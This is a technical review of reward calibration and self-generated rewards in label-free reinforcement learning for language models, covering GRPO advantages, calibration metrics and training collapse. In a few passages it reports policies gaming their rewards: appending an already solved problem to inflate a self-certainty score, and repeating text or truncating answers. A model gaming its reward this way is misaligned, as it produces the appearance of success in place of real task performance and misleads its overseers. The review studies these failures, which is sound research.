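# Reward calibration and self-generated rewards in unsupervised reinforcement learning for language models

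## Background: training without answer labels, and what a calibrated reward is

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker usually scores each attempt against the right answer or a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It depends on answer keys, which are expensive to produce and don't exist for many problems.

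Unsupervised reinforcement learning trains a model without answer labels. The reward comes instead from the model's own outputs, for example from how often its answers agree, or from a model acting as a judge. These rewards are sometimes wrong, and an algorithm that treats them all as equally reliable will reinforce wrong answers along with right ones. Reward calibration means adjusting a reward so that its size matches the probability that the response is correct. Whether this adjustment affects training depends on the arithmetic in the training algorithm, which can cancel it entirely in the most common setup.

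### From prompt to update

The model being trained is called the policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the standard formal setup. At each step, the policy assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), given the prompt and the text so far. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximise the expected total reward. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the policy receives it once, at the end of the response.

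Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, or rollouts, and a checker or reward model assigns rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from that mean. The advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than its group. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. If it is positive, the update makes those tokens more probable in that context; if it is negative, less probable; and its size sets the strength of the push. The next round samples from the updated policy. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question, while 8 or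 16 is now common. (The full objective also limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, and often adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Neither changes the arithmetic below.)

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It keeps the subtraction of $\mu$ but drops the division by $\sigma$, so that $A_i = R_i - \mu$. The paper argues that dividing by $\sigma$ distorts how much each question counts. When the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails a question, the rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it inflates the advantages. Dr. GRPO also drops a separate division by response length, which had favoured short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

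Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of this effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the update points from the incorrect rollouts towards the correct ones, and its length is proportional to $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ under GRPO and to $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO. With eight rollouts, a prompt with one correct answer gets about 66% of the weight of an evenly split prompt under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. When the eight are all correct or all incorrect, $\sigma$ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing under either rule. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

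### When there is no reference answer

With an answer key, the reward for a response depends only on that response. Without one, the usual substitute is the most common answer in the group of sampled responses. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes each response's reward depend on which other responses the policy happened to sample. They fixed one correct and one incorrect response to a prompt and drew 100 fresh sets of 15 other responses for each. Under self-rewarding methods, the advantage of the same response often changed sign from one set to the next. With an answer key, the size of the advantage varied, but it was never negative for the correct response or positive for the incorrect one. The demonstration used selected prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the sign flips across a whole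 training run.

GRPO has no safeguard against errors in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* notes that algorithms in GRPO's family rely fully on the reward signal, and that even PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps, contains roughly 20% incorrect annotations.

Papers use "unsupervised" and "label-free" for several quite different training setups, so it helps to check which labels and outside models each method uses.

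The strictest setting has no labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides the rewards available in this setting into certainty-based rewards, computed from the policy's token probabilities, and ensemble-based rewards, computed from agreement among rollouts.

A small labelled set changes the problem because it ties the reward to some known answers. *TraPO* (2025) combines 1,000 labelled problems with 3,000 unlabelled ones. It reports in-domain performance 4.3% above the best unsupervised baseline, which used 45,000 unlabelled problems, and 3.2% above training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone. Labels can also be added during training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to identify the prompts where a true label would correct the update most, and obtain labels for up to 20% of prompts.

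In the remaining setting, a separate model acts as a judge and scores the policy's responses. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards the policy with the average log-probability that a second model assigns to its response. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts such judges as label-free because no human annotates anything. It also lists their drawbacks, which are sensitivity to the judge's prompt, extra computation, and the risk that the judge's biases pass into the policy. The boundary between this setting and the no-label setting is not clear-cut. He and colleagues classify rewards from a policy that verifies its own solutions as "external", because checking can be easier than solving, whereas Chen and colleagues use that word only for a separate model.

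Some methods belong to two settings at once. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, call their reward "reference-free", and it doesn't use the answers to the training problems. But it comes from a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model, which scores a policy of 1.7 billion parameters. They also converted the judge's scores to probabilities using Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve, on 1,024 labelled responses from other models. This is much more outside help than a policy gets from voting over its own answers, and results from the two shouldn't be read as evidence about the same thing.

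### What it means for a reward to be calibrated

By Agnihotri and Kapoor's definition, a reward is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the responses that receive a score of 0.8 are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of responses and is separate from accuracy. Measuring it requires a score and a correctness verdict for each response, so even a method that trains without labels needs some labels to check its calibration.

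Suppose a judge scores ten responses, five of which are correct:

| Score | Responses | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the responses into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct responses, weighting each bin by its number of responses. With one bin per row, ECE is $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. The result depends on the choice of bins. Pooling the two lower rows reduces ECE to 0.06 without changing any score, because the 0.6s, which are too high, exactly offset the 0.2s, which are too low. The usual citation for ECE on neural networks is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found that calibration can get worse while classification accuracy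 improves.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between each response's score and its outcome, counting a correct response as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. The four responses at 0.9 contribute $3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.84$, the two at 0.6 contribute 0.52, and the four at 0.2 contribute 0.76, so the Brier score is $2.12/10 = 0.212$.

AUROC measures only ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct response has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. The table has 25 such pairs, which yield 18.5 wins, so AUROC is 0.74. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

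Now compare the original scores with three alternatives for the same ten responses:

| Scores given to the three rows | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.212 | 0.74 |
| Corrected: 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.74 |
| Halved: 0.45, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.253 | 0.74 |
| Constant: 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The constant guess has perfect ECE because half the responses are correct and every score is 0.5, but it doesn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn about this case in *CALIBER*. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward is useful. With a constant reward, all rollouts in a group score the same, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing.

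The Brier score does register the difference, and *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the decomposition that shows how. One part measures miscalibration. The other, refinement, measures how mixed the responses at each score are. The original scores split into 0.012 plus 0.200. Correcting them removes the 0.012 and leaves the 0.200, since relabelling the rows can't separate right from wrong within a row. The constant guess has no miscalibration and a refinement term of 0.250. (The corrected scores look perfect here only because the correction uses the same ten outcomes as the test.)

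Finlay and colleagues distinguish the probability that the policy solves a given prompt, averaged over its rollouts, from the probability that a particular response is correct. The prompt-level probability is the same for every rollout in the group, and GRPO handles such values awkwardly.

### What rescaling can change

Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Suppose we only half trust the reward on this prompt and multiply all four rewards by 0.5. The rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation both become 0.25, and the advantages are unchanged, so the reliability weight has no effect. Any positive factor common to the group cancels this way, and so does any constant added to all rewards. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation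 is very slightly inexact.) Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages go from ±0.5 to ±0.25, and the prompt's contribution to the update halves, as intended.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version for groups with only two distinct reward values. If a fraction $\rho$ of the rollouts gets the higher value, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ and $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$, whatever the two values are. They encountered the problem while training a model, with answer labels, to abstain unless its chance of being right exceeds a target $p$ stated in the prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9. In a group containing only correct and incorrect answers, both penalties produce the same advantages. When they reproduced the earlier GRPO-based method, abstention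 rates for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were nearly the same throughout training. Their method removes the division, and its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target went from 0.1 to 0.9. It also changes the reward scale during training, so the division may not account for the whole difference.

A reliability weight for a whole prompt must therefore be applied to the advantage after the division, or the division must be removed. Of the unlabelled prompts, Wang, Lu and colleagues keep for the update only those whose pseudo-label (the majority answer, treated as correct) looks reliable, and multiply each one's advantages by the estimated probability that the pseudo-label is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor remove the division by using the Dr. GRPO rule, so a calibrated reward keeps its original scale in the update.

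The word "calibration" can also mislead when it is applied to advantages. Wang, Liu and colleagues average each response's advantage over many possible groups, which shrinks the advantages on prompts where the vote is unstable. This also shrinks the overall update, so they scale it back up by a single factor for the whole batch. A separate factor for each prompt would have undone the reduction on the unstable prompts. They call the batch-wide rescaling "calibration", though it involves no probability of correctness.

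Weights that differ between rollouts can change a GRPO update. If we trust the first correct rollout fully and the second only half, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and the advantages are about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90. Dividing by the standard deviation fixes the overall size of the advantages but preserves their proportions, so credit moves from the doubtful rollout to the trusted one. Similarly, correcting the judge's scores from 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 changes the update when all three occur in one group, because their relative spacing changes, whereas halving all three scores has no effect.

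With graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small differences, which is arguably worse than losing a weight. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong and a good judge scores them 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as it would give two certainly correct answers and two certainly wrong ones. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips this division, the advantages are ±0.01, a fiftieth of what two certainly correct and two certainly wrong answers would get. Differences this small would be common, since 57% of groups in Agnihotri and Kapoor's training runs were entirely right or entirely wrong.

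## Rewards a model derives from its own answers, and why long training on them fails

Without an answer key or a separate judge, the reward has to come from the policy's own samples and token probabilities. Training on such a reward often raises accuracy at first, sometimes by about as much as training with an answer key would. If training continues long enough on a large set of problems, accuracy usually falls, and the policy ends up giving wrong answers with near-total confidence.

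### The main signals

Suppose the policy samples $G$ responses to a prompt, and $n(a)$ of them end in answer $a$. A response consists of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$. The main rewards are then:

| Reward | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the response ends in the most common answer, otherwise 0 | Agreement with the leading answer |
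| Answer frequency | $n(a)/G$ | Share of responses with the same answer |
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_t\sum_v \log\big(V p_t(v)\big)$ | Average distance of the next-token probabilities from a uniform guess |
| Negative token entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ | How concentrated the next-token probabilities are |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | How probable the sampled tokens were, on average |
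| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | How probable the whole response was |

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses majority vote as the reward. EMPO's reward is based on answer frequency. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), EMPO groups answers by meaning, so two differently worded answers can count as one.

The choice between majority-vote and answer-frequency rewards matters when the correct answer is a close second. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and eight responses give 12 four times, 15 three times and 7 once. Under majority voting, GRPO gives the 12s an advantage of +1 and everything else −1. Under answer frequency, the advantages are about +0.77 for 12, −0.26 for 15 and −2.32 for 7. The update still favours the wrong answer, but it pushes the correct one down much less. If the group contains only two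 distinct answers, both rewards produce the same advantages after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, except in a tie.

The remaining rewards use token probabilities and don't require comparing final answers, so they can also score a program or an essay. Rewards based on entropy and self-certainty both favour concentrated probabilities, but they respond differently once the policy is already confident. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If the three small probabilities each shrink to 0.001, entropy falls only to 0.02, close to its minimum of zero, while self-certainty rises to 3.80. Self-certainty has no maximum, and it depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are.

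### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues train on the test questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, they sample 64 responses, take a majority vote, and use 32 of them to update the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, though its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the model's learning curve stayed close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the answer key.

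These gains came even though the most common answer was initially correct on only 37% of the AIME problems. Even so, 92% of the individual rewards matched what an answer key would have assigned, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". If the wrong answers are scattered, most of them also differ from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly receive zero.

Reward accuracy can be high, as with that 92%, even when the update reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose that, of 64 responses, ten agree on a wrong answer, two are correct, and the other 52 give scattered wrong answers. The vote assigns the right reward to 52 of the 64, or 81%. But all ten positive rewards go to a wrong answer, with an advantage of about +2.3 each, and the two correct responses get −0.43, the same as the scattered errors.

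Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward and called the method Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset and compared it with GRPO using the answer key and GRPO using a vote. The table shows accuracy in percent on two mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks:

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
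|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models trained with Intuitor's self-certainty reward scored slightly lower in mathematics than models trained with the answer key, but much higher in programming, which was not part of the training. The programming advantage was much smaller with larger models. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with the answer key, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 30.0% and 29.6%.

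The results also depended on the setup. The original recipe failed from the start at 7 billion parameters: the model solved the given problem and then moved on to an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses. In another test, they computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when they computed the score with the current policy.

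### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues, in their study of how far unsupervised training scales, explain the early gains as sharpening. Training concentrates the policy on answers that it already preferred, which helps if those answers are right. Their derivation uses majority voting and a standard objective that trades reward against distance from the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

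The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_k$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Hold the reward fixed and set the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A response with the majority answer has reward 1, so its probability is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ before normalisation. Every other response has reward 0 and a factor of 1. Let $p$ be the total probability of responses that give the majority answer. Adding them up gives

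$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ each round. With $\beta = 1$, a starting probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. These numbers are the same whether the majority is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer.

A real gradient update moves $p$ only part of the way to $p^*$. By the theorem, $p$ still converges to 1, and the remaining probability $1-p$ eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. If every update reached $p^*$, that factor would be $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 for $\beta = 1$. In the limit, responses with the original majority answer keep their relative probabilities, and all other responses have probability zero.

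The proof assumes that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance and that the majority answer never changes during training.

The formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed. The default runs by He and colleagues used no KL penalty, so there was no actual $\beta$ to put into it. With the penalty of 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues used, the odds would grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ in one complete round. In practice, sharpening is gradual because each gradient step is small.

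For the entropy and probability rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument. A more probable response gets a higher reward, which makes it even more probable. They leave self-certainty for separate analysis because a more probable response doesn't always have higher self-certainty.

### Does the majority answer stay the same?

The assumption of a fixed majority is reasonable when a model trains on one problem at a time with many samples. If each update raises the probability of the leading answer, no other answer should overtake it. He et al. checked this on four MATH-500 problems, training on each separately with 1,024 rollouts per step. In all four cases the initial leading answer stayed in the lead, and its share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

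In ordinary training with eight rollouts, the sampled majority can differ from the policy's most probable answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error from the case where the most probable answer is itself wrong. Updates on other problems also change the policy, and the proof does not account for these updates.

He and colleagues' own results show that majority answers change during training. They sampled 1,024 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of competition problems, and the majority answer was right for 50.8% of the problems. After TTRL on the same problems, single responses were right 68.1% of the time. If every problem had converged on its original majority answer, accuracy would have ended at about 50.8%.

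A fixed majority also can't explain why accuracy collapses. Majority answers are usually right more often than single responses, so if every problem settled on its initial majority, accuracy on the training problems would rise to the majority's level and stay there. For accuracy to fall below its starting point, correct majorities have to turn into wrong ones, which the theorem rules out by assumption. The theorem therefore describes only the early phase of training.

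### What happens in longer runs

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and 64 problems per step. They tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 responses per problem. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with the answer key. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, and so did the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key.

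Tuning changed when the collapse happened. The most stable choice was to use each batch of rollouts for a single update. With 64 small updates per batch, most updates relied on rewards from an outdated policy, and the run collapsed within 20 steps. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps. Using more rollouts brought collapse sooner. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data, roughly 270 steps. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of the policy's most probable answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct. When He and colleagues combined all the stabilising choices and kept training, the policy collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes.

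The five rewards they compared failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly and did not collapse within one pass.
- **Very short responses.** Sequence probability multiplies one factor per token, and each factor is at most 1. A response of 100 tokens with probability 0.99 each scores 0.37, and one of 200 such tokens scores 0.13. The policy learned to answer in as few tokens as possible.
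- **Repetition.** Token entropy and average log-probability are averages over the response. Padding a response with highly predictable text improves the average, so the policy learned to repeat itself.

He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over response length would probably remove the bias towards short responses. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the bias reversed. Training Qwen2.5-3B on the total log-probability quickly shortened its responses, while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the average made its responses too long. Accuracy fell in both cases. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on entropy, it ended up printing the same character whatever the prompt.

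He et al. trained on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, for 100 passes each, with average log-probability as the reward. The policy's most likely response, found by choosing the most probable token at each position, became correct on two problems and incorrect on one. On the other 22, the policy only grew more confident in its original answer. The result depended mainly on whether the highest-scoring rollout tended to be correct.

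Training on one problem could still correct the answer to another. He et al. picked six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. The policy became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems, but its answers to two problems it had not trained on changed from wrong to right.

He et al. tested the effect of training set size by drawing subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems and training on each for 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds and got the same pattern. Repeating the same problems can't be what causes the collapse, because the policy saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

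Even wrong pseudo-labels did little damage when the training set was small. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and held more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps every pseudo-label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. They suspect that training on a small set changes the policy only locally. In support, they found that the policy's KL divergence from the starting model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

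He and colleagues also used collapse as a diagnostic. They defined the Model Collapse Step as the point at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards agree with the answer key. Agreement that low means nearly all rollouts give the same wrong answer on nearly every problem, since a wrong answer outside the majority would get zero from both the vote and the answer key. Across seven models, a later collapse went with a larger gain from ordinary training on labelled problems. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with labels. The training needs no labels, but finding the collapse step as defined requires the answer key, even though the paper describes the indicator as label-free.

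### How correct answers disappear

An average accuracy curve can hide problems whose majority answer changes from correct to wrong. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through TTRL. Across three models, 44.5% of problems were solvable at the start and stayed so, 21.6% were solvable at the start but got worse, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

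The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because large gains on problems it could already partly solve outweighed the losses.

Lin and colleagues then looked at the problems that ended up degraded or that the model always got wrong. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems early in training and almost none by the final third. Some decline is expected because the problems were chosen for their bad outcome. The high starting share is more informative, because it means the correct answer was often ahead before training suppressed it. Problems that got worse rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer is still in contention,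 the correct-answer extinction window.

The flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, is a sign of the window that can be measured without labels. It rises early in training and then drops as the policy settles. While it was high, 41.1% of the Llama model's MATH-500 samples were correct, compared with 3.3% after it dropped. The early rise is also direct evidence that the majority answers are not fixed.

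Lin and colleagues use the flip rate in their method, TTRL-Guard. It gives less weight to problems whose majority answer keeps changing, adds a small reward for common minority answers, and skips some updates on problems that were once contested and now look settled. On the Llama model, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2%. The accuracy gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (42.3% to 45.5%) and Qwen3-4B (57.6% to 59.7%).

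The paper first defines the weight as a factor on the reward, where GRPO would cancel it, but the final training objective applies it to each problem's loss, where it takes effect.

### How problems influence one another

All prompts share the same model parameters, so in normal batches the other prompts' gradients affect a prompt's output more than its own label does. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that with 64 to 128 prompts per batch, less than 1% of the change in a prompt's output came from that prompt's own gradient. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts. By a first-order estimate, the update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the other prompts' gradients changed the parameters in a useful direction.

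Wrong labels do little harm if their errors are independent. If each correct 0-or-1 reward $r$ flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original size. The random part averages out over a large batch.

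Wilson and colleagues confirmed that random flips of up to 30% left the direction unchanged. When they instead flipped the same fraction by a rule, choosing the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, the direction was lost. Errors that follow a pattern add up across prompts, and a larger batch doesn't remove them.

Majority-vote errors looked random. On five models, after correction for sampling noise, updates based on the majority vote and on the answer key pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. This helps explain how training on majority votes can correct a model's wrong majority answers. On problems outside the training set, wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. But these are measurements of single updates. Wilson and colleagues checked how well the errors lined up at the start and after 10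 and 20 steps, long before He and colleagues saw collapse in their most stable runs. Even in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, training with the answer key gave better final results than training with the majority vote.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of how the problems later come to err together. The model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. The log-odds of the first answer on problem $i$ are

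$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, $v$ could be a general preference for a certain number or answer format. If the first answer has probability $p$ and the policy takes three samples, the expected push from majority voting is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when the first answer leads and negative when the second does. Each problem supplies $1/N$ of the training signal, so $u_i$ moves at a rate proportional to $F(z_i)/N$. The shared parameter receives the signal from every problem, so its effect on each $z_i$ is proportional to $\lambda^2$ times the average of $F$, which doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

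If half the problems favour each answer, the pushes on $v$ cancel. Sampling noise will upset the balance slightly. As long as most problems are undecided, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79, a small shift towards one answer strengthens the push in that direction and the imbalance grows. Once the problems are more confident than that, the imbalance dies away. The outcome depends on whether individual problems settle before the shared shift is big enough to flip the minority. Settling takes longer with more problems, while the shared shift grows at the same speed, so there is a critical number of problems:

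$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the initial confidence in log-odds, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. Above $N_c$, every problem ends with the same answer. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. He and colleagues saw collapse at similar sizes, but the match is not evidence for the model, because $\lambda$ was a free choice.

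A better test used a small Transformer that compares the sums of two groups of three digits. Ding built a version in which no parameter could move all answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added such a parameter back, collapse returned, and it happened more often when the parameter was stronger. Predictions of collapse based on measurements of the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, although they did rank the riskier runs higher. Feature learning, which changes the links between problems during training, explains some of the errors.

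Rewarding balanced answers did not solve the problem. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across a batch. The Transformer stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern, unrelated to the task, came to determine its answers. A check for identical answers alone would have missed this failure.

### Is collapse inevitable?

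He et al. describe eventual collapse as inevitable for rewards of this kind. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory for majority voting with shared parameters. In its analysis, training always ends with one answer for every input. It also proves that this collapse does not occur in that analysis if the update skips the tokens of the final answer and trains only the reasoning before it. Even in that setting, collapse therefore depends on how the method applies the reward.

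Reports of stable training are easier to compare with reports of collapse once the run lengths are side by side:

| Source and reward | Training problems | Length of run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, vote | 30 (AIME 2024) | 80 episodes | Rose |
| Zuo and colleagues, vote | 500 (MATH-500) | 10 episodes | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues, self-certainty | 7,500 | 2 passes, about 117 updates | Rose, then held |
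| He and colleagues, vote | 32 | 600 updates | Stable |
| He and colleagues, vote | 512 | 600 updates | Collapsed |
| He and colleagues, vote, most stable settings | about 17,000 | about 1,000 updates | Collapsed |

Intuitor's stability is weak evidence that it would hold up in long training. The two-pass comparison in the table covered about 15,000 problem attempts, and Intuitor's main run was shorter than that. The most stable run by He and colleagues covered about 64,000 before it failed. Still, self-certainty seems more stable than the alternatives. In the two-pass comparison, entropy training reached a similar peak and then declined steadily. He and colleagues also report that self-certainty was the only reward for which a KL penalty prevented collapse in their tests, although accuracy improved little with the penalty.

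TTRL's AIME run used 30 problems, which is in the range where He and colleagues found no collapse. Its MATH-500 run used 500, which is outside that range and close to the 512 at which their runs failed, but 10 episodes may have been too few for a collapse to appear. Later improvements on TTRL have often used the same small benchmarks. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) have the policy paraphrase each test question and train on the paraphrases as well. Qwen3-4B's average over four benchmarks was 31.7% before training, 54.0% with TTRL and 61.5% with their method. Their benchmarks have at most 500 questions, so we can't infer from this result what would happen with 17,000.

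Other methods make the vote harder to corrupt. Co-rewarding, for example, checks agreement across rewordings of a question or uses a slowly changing copy of the policy as a teacher. *Learning What to Practice* reports that SRT, which also trains on majority votes, improved at first but collapsed in longer runs. Filtering out questions with low agreement delayed the collapse.

Information from outside the vote can help more. Wang and colleagues obtained true labels for selected prompts and found that well-chosen labels substantially reduced collapse, though one of their models still tended to fail without a KL penalty. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. The reward's accuracy dipped around step 200 and then recovered, while the number of correct solutions kept rising.

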